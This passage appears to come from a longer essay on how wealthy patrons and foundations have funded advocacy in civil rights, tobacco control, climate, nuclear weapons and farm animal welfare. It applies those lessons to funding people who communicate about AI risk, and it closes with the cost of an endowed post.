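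A trade association can begin with a few firms whose staff already know each other and charge their travel to the company. A citizen group has to find supporters who are scattered across the country and have never met, so it needs staff before it has members to pay them. People worried about AI face the same problem as the citizen group. They have no common workplace or church through which to organise, so a patron has to pay for the work of finding supporters.

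Rich individuals took the most risks. Among groups that had received money from individuals, 42 per cent got it at the start, with no other kind of patron involved. The figure was 16 per cent for foundations and 13 per cent for government agencies, which usually waited until a group had a record. Patrons who helped to start a group tended to keep supporting it. That is encouraging for an advocate whose first funding comes from Jaan Tallinn, but it also means many groups never became independent of their first donor.

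Students for a Democratic Society, a radical student movement, had more than 20,000 dues-paying members and over 300 full-time field workers in 1966, but its main source of income was grants from the United Auto Workers, a trade union. The union stopped paying as the students moved towards revolution, and Walker reports that the staff and central office collapsed almost immediately. The lost grants were not the only cause, since factions were already fighting, but members' dues were not enough to keep the staff employed.

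The National Student Association, another student organisation, nearly collapsed in 1967 after the public learned that the CIA had been funding it for years. Campaigns that keep their donors secret, as Irreplaceable does, face a milder version of that risk even if the donors are respectable.

Walker acknowledged that his survey reached only groups that still existed in 1980, so it can't show how many groups failed despite having a patron. A later survey of founders also gives reason to doubt how much patrons explain. *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization* rejects any strong version of Walker's argument, because independent founders had started most public interest groups and only a minority had formed at a patron's request. *Toward an Explanation of Public Interest Group Formation and Proliferation* (1996), based on 60 founders, lists more active patrons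 as one of several reasons the number of groups grew, along with rising education and affluence.

The two findings are compatible. Walker asked whether a group had received any outside money at the start, so a determined founder with money from a patron fits both findings. Liron Shapira, who paid for his producer with Bitcoin from a viewer, is one example.

Money doesn't guarantee success either. Marshall Ganz studied two unions that tried to organise California's farm workers between 1959 and 1966, and the one with fewer resources won. According to the summary in *Soc 924*, Ganz credits the win to better strategy, which came from leaders who were more motivated and better informed about the workers.

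### Did patrons tame the civil rights movement?

The civil rights movement is the best-studied case of outside money in a protest movement. If foundations pushed it towards moderate demands, a communicator on AI risk has reason to fear similar pressure from funders. *Freedom Funders and the Civil Rights Movement* (Dobson, 2014), a report for a group that monitors philanthropy, describes the support a handful of foundations gave the leading organisations as modest but useful. *Black Liberation and the Foundations of Social Control* (2015) argues instead that foundations backed moderates and sidelined the radicals who were responsible for more of the action.

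Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested both ideas in 1986 by comparing newspaper records of protests with records of grants. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides that summarises the study, protest came before the money, so foundations did not create the movement. Funding favoured moderate organisations, especially after the mid-1960s, and fell after 1973, when disruption had declined. The money "channeled" recipients in a moderate direction. But donors knowingly funded some militant groups, apparently to help them. The grants also did not seem to distract the wider movement from its more militant agenda of black power.

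This result is less sinister than the critics' version, but more worrying for anyone who wants a career in advocacy. Donors funded a movement that was already too prominent to ignore, and many lost interest once things calmed down. Someone hired in 1970 could have done the job well and still been out of work in 1975.

Herbert Haines studied how militants affected the income of moderates, using figures on the outside income of seven black and civil rights organisations, from the cautious National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. The figures covered gifts from individuals, churches, unions, foundations, companies and government (Morgan, 1990, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*). The moderates' income rose as other groups became more radical. Haines concluded that militancy had made donors more willing to fund a moderate alternative, an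 effect he called a positive radical flank effect.

Rising income alone is weak evidence, since new laws, television coverage and general prosperity could also have increased donations. But some donors explained their motives. McCarthy and Zald cite a survey of 247 of America's largest companies, in which the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) and the Urban League were among the main beneficiaries of new giving and only three firms gave to the more militant groups. One San Francisco executive wanted to support neighbourhood projects and "avoid the kind of demonstrations that have hurt a few competitors".

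If AI risk works the same way, PauseAI's marches could raise money for a think tank that wants safety audits and help create a job there that none of the marchers is likely to get.

Donors can also change a group's priorities before it becomes famous. In the early twentieth century, the NAACP turned from fighting lynching and mob violence towards education. In *The Price of Civil Rights*, Megan Ming Francis attributes much of this change to the group's biggest funder, the Garland Fund, and calls the process "movement capture". Nonprofit Quarterly's *Exploring the Problem of Black Movement Capture by White-Dominated Philanthropy* (2019) describes movement capture as wealthy funders' power to change activists' priorities, even when the funders mean well.

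The legal campaign on education eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. An agenda captured by a funder can therefore still do great good. But the people most at risk from lynch mobs might have chosen differently, and they had no say in the grant. An AI funder who wants a moderate message can have a similar conflict with a communicator who thinks there are only a few years left.

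### Tobacco control

The sociologists' findings come mostly from the 1960s and 1970s. Four later causes show how similar patterns worked in practice, but none can isolate the effect of funding, because donors choose causes that already look promising and nobody can rerun a campaign without the money. Historians also write more about campaigns that won.

The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large American health charity, spent roughly $700 million on tobacco control between 1991 and 2009. Much of this paid for research and treatment, but it also created full-time campaigning jobs. A programme called SmokeLess States supported coalitions that employed organisers and press staff across the country. In 1996 the foundation helped start what became the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, which had its own lobbyists and media team. Because of the tax rules on foundations, grantees had to find other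 money for lobbying.

As its name indicates, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids framed its argument around children, since far fewer people would defend selling cigarettes to a child than would defend an adult's right to smoke. Its professional staff were also willing to negotiate. In 1997 the campaign's Matthew Myers joined talks between the tobacco companies and state attorneys general. The resulting deal would have given the companies some protection from lawsuits in exchange for large payments and new restrictions. Other advocates attacked Myers for conceding too much, and Congress never passed the deal. His willingness to compromise looks like the moderation that Jenkins and Eckert described, although he may simply have thought the deal was the best available.

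Tobacco companies paid for the best-known anti-smoking advertisements. A 1998 settlement with the states required them to finance the foundation now called Truth Initiative, whose "truth" campaign told teenagers that the industry was manipulating them. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues compared areas where the advertisements had run more and less often, and estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22 per cent of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002. No campaign on AI risk has evidence nearly this good. The smoking estimate was possible because researchers could ask teenagers whether they smoked, and because exposure to the advertisements varied from place to place.

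SmokeLess States ended in 2004, and the foundation wound down most of its other tobacco work over the following years. State coalitions lost a major supporter just as many states were cutting their own anti-smoking budgets. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids did better because it gained funding from Michael Bloomberg, who began giving very large sums to tobacco control worldwide in 2006. Truth Initiative lost its biggest annual payments after 2003 but had invested enough of the settlement money to continue.

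### Climate change

Foundations have funded environmental campaigning for much longer than work on AI, and the money is still concentrated. In *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement*, Jenkins, Carmichael and colleagues found that grants favoured older organisations and those that avoided protest. More than half of the money went to the top 20 recipients, and a third of those had been leading recipients for over five decades. This suggests that a few organisations can offer stable careers for a long time, and that newcomers have difficulty becoming one of them. Even so, environmental justice and other alternative approaches received over 5 per cent of grants in 2000.

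The Climate Emergency Fund started in 2019 to support protesters whom large foundations avoided. One of its founding donors was Aileen Getty, whose grandfather made his fortune in oil. It has funded groups including Just Stop Oil, whose supporters blocked British roads and threw soup at the glass over a Van Gogh painting. The fund says it pays only for legal activities, such as recruitment and training. Its grants let some people organise full time, but the work carried a risk of prison. In 2024 a British court sentenced five people to between four and five years for planning to block a motorway, although an appeal court later shortened the sentences.

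Markus Ostarek and colleagues used one of the motorway protests to test Haines's idea, surveying the same people before and after it. They reported in 2024 that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The change was small and was in opinion rather than income, but it gives the radical flank effect some support outside the civil rights movement. Just Stop Oil announced in 2025 that it would end its street protests, saying that its demand for no new oil and gas licences had become government policy.

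Independent video makers have mostly relied on viewers and sponsors. Rollie Williams, a comedian with a master's degree in climate science and policy, partly funds his channel Climate Town through viewers' monthly payments. Breakthrough Energy, Bill Gates's climate organisation, helped pay for climate videos by Kurzgesagt, a channel it does not own.

In March 2025 Breakthrough Energy, Bill Gates's climate organisation, cut dozens of jobs, including its policy and advocacy teams in the United States and Europe. Gates, one of the richest people in the world, could still afford to pay them, but his priorities had changed. The cuts came even though most governments officially recognised climate change as a problem.

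Devex's *Should philanthropic organizations partner with social movements* reports that only 10 per cent of American grantmakers' money went to advocacy of any kind in 2021, and that less than 1 per cent in Europe went to grassroots and movement-building work. Donors' preference for other activities is therefore not peculiar to AI risk, and a complaint that AI funders neglect advocacy should compare them with funders in general.

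### Nuclear weapons

Work on nuclear weapons resembles work on AI risk more closely, because both concern a catastrophe that campaigners hope will never happen. It also shows the risk of depending heavily on one donor. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, the field's largest private funder, announced that it was leaving. By various estimates, it had been providing a third or more of all foundation money for nuclear policy.

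MacArthur's programme paid mainly for researchers, policy specialists and former officials at think tanks and universities. They briefed governments and wrote about treaties, weapons-grade material and the risk of accidental war. Relatively few were paid to speak to a mass audience. The public had been much more involved in the early 1980s, when the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals drew perhaps a million people to a single rally in New York. After the Cold War, the public lost interest and the remaining jobs went to experts, whose language was better suited to officials than to voters.

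The MacArthur Foundation left the nuclear field partly because consultants had concluded that its main programme was unlikely to reach its goal. It gave about $30 million in final grants to ease the transition and ended its funding in 2023. Russia invaded Ukraine during the withdrawal, so organisations were looking for new donors while the danger of nuclear war was in the news every day. Longview Philanthropy started a fund for nuclear work, which helped but could not immediately replace MacArthur's funding.

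MacArthur set a goal, checked its progress and gave notice before leaving, as a careful donor should. But a policy that is sensible for one grant can be harmful when the donor supports much of a field, because people with twenty years' experience may take other jobs and not come back. Coefficient Giving provides an even larger share of the money for AI safety than MacArthur did for its field.

A cause can survive years of little support if somebody maintains its knowledge and contacts. Verta Taylor interviewed 57 women who had campaigned for women's rights between 1945 and the 1960s, when the movement had supposedly died. *Soc 924* reports her finding that small, committed organisations had carried people and ideas from one wave of activism to the next. These organisations were exclusive and centralised, so they would have been poor at reaching a mass audience, but they still existed when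 one appeared. *Organizational Issues* draws on Suzanne Staggenborg's research on abortion rights groups to add that professional staff help organisations survive bad times and also move them towards more conventional tactics.

### Farm animal welfare

Farm animal campaigners found a kind of advocacy whose results donors can check. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $2.5 million in total to three American groups pressing food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The campaigners asked companies for a public pledge with a deadline. If a company refused, they might run advertisements, publish undercover footage or protest outside its restaurants.

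A successful cage-free campaign produces a pledge from a named company, with a deadline and a number of hens affected. By the campaigners' own count, companies have met roughly nine in ten of the pledges that have fallen due. In 2015 less than a tenth of American laying hens were cage-free, and by 2024 about 40 per cent were. Several states banned cages in the same period and some companies might have changed anyway, so the increase can't all be attributed to the campaigns. In 2019 Saulius Šimčikas estimated for Rethink Priorities that each dollar spent on corporate campaigns had affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life. That range is wide, but it describes an effect on chickens, while the comparable estimates for AI risk videos cover only minutes watched.

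The work supports negotiators, investigators, organisers and people who check whether companies keep their promises. Several groups now offer such jobs in many countries, so an experienced campaigner can change employers without leaving the cause. But the message has narrowed. Corporate campaigners ask for larger cages or none, and rarely ask customers to stop eating eggs. Critics such as the legal scholar Gary Francione object that this approach makes people more comfortable about using animals.

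Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this pull towards whatever a donor can count. An AI risk funder could similarly count lawmakers' signatures or companies' safety commitments. But a politician gives up little by signing ControlAI's statement, whereas a restaurant chain that stops using caged eggs has to pay more for eggs.

In 2024 Good Ventures, which also provides much of the money for AI risk work, stopped funding some parts of animal welfare, including work on wild animals and invertebrates. Groups in those areas had to look for other donors, while the cage-free campaigns kept their support. The cuts did not follow a collapse in the foundation's wealth.

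### Where AI risk differs

By the time the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation entered tobacco control, doctors could point to hundreds of thousands of Americans killed by smoking every year. Animal campaigners can show footage of cages, and climate campaigners can point to floods and fires. Survivors of Hiroshima could describe what a nuclear weapon does to a city. An advocate who warns that AI might escape human control can describe experiments and the incidents of 2026, but the catastrophe has not happened. This makes results harder to measure and gives donors fewer reasons to stay if several years pass without disaster. The public may see each quiet year as evidence that the warnings were wrong, even if they helped prevent a disaster.

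The donors' interests also differ. Critics of tobacco control pointed out that the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation owed its wealth to Johnson & Johnson, which has sold products that help smokers give up nicotine. Any influence this had on the foundation would have favoured discouraging cigarettes. Getty's family sold its oil company in 1984, so she could fund attacks on the oil industry without reducing the value of her own shares in that company. Several large donors to AI safety still hold shares in the companies that advocates want to restrain, so they may have the most money to give when those companies are doing well.

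### An endowed post

A donor can give a communicator lasting independence by paying for the job permanently. In 1995 Charles Simonyi, a Hungarian-American software developer who had made his fortune at Microsoft, endowed a post at Oxford for the public understanding of science, reportedly with £1.5 million. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins held it first, followed in 2008 by the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy. The post gives its holder the standing of an Oxford professor and time to write, lecture and broadcast.

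An endowed chair also protects its holder from the donor. Dawkins published *The God Delusion*, a fierce attack on religion, while he held the chair. A grantmaker worried about controversy might have declined to renew his funding, but his post didn't depend on a grant. The university still chooses the holder, and Simonyi wanted someone who had made an original contribution to research. A post like this therefore suits an established scholar such as Yoshua Bengio much better than a talented presenter with no academic record. It might also help with the Sagan effect, because it makes public communication part of a serious academic job.

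To pay someone $150,000 a year indefinitely, an endowment that pays out 4 per cent a year needs

$150,000 ÷ 0.04 = $3.75 million

The investments must earn about 4 per cent after inflation and fees, or the salary will gradually lose value. If pension, insurance and office costs add 30 per cent, the post costs $195,000 a year and the endowment must be $4.9 million. For the same money, the Center for AI Policy could have kept its whole team of ten for about three years.

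Many donors to AI risk work expect the most important decisions within a decade, perhaps within a few years. To them, an endowment wastes money by reserving most of it for a period when the job may no longer matter. A fixed term is far cheaper. If the fund earns 4 per cent after inflation and is allowed to run down to zero, ten years of the same salary costs

$150,000 × (1 − 1.04^−10) ÷ 0.04 ≈ $1.22 million

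The $3.75 million needed for one permanent post would therefore pay for three people for ten years each. If AI develops more slowly than the donor expects, all three will need new funding at the same time, though some of them should by then have an audience that can help fund them. To protect them in case the donor has a change of heart, the donor would have to hand over the money at the start, as Simonyi did, instead of promising to pay it each year.
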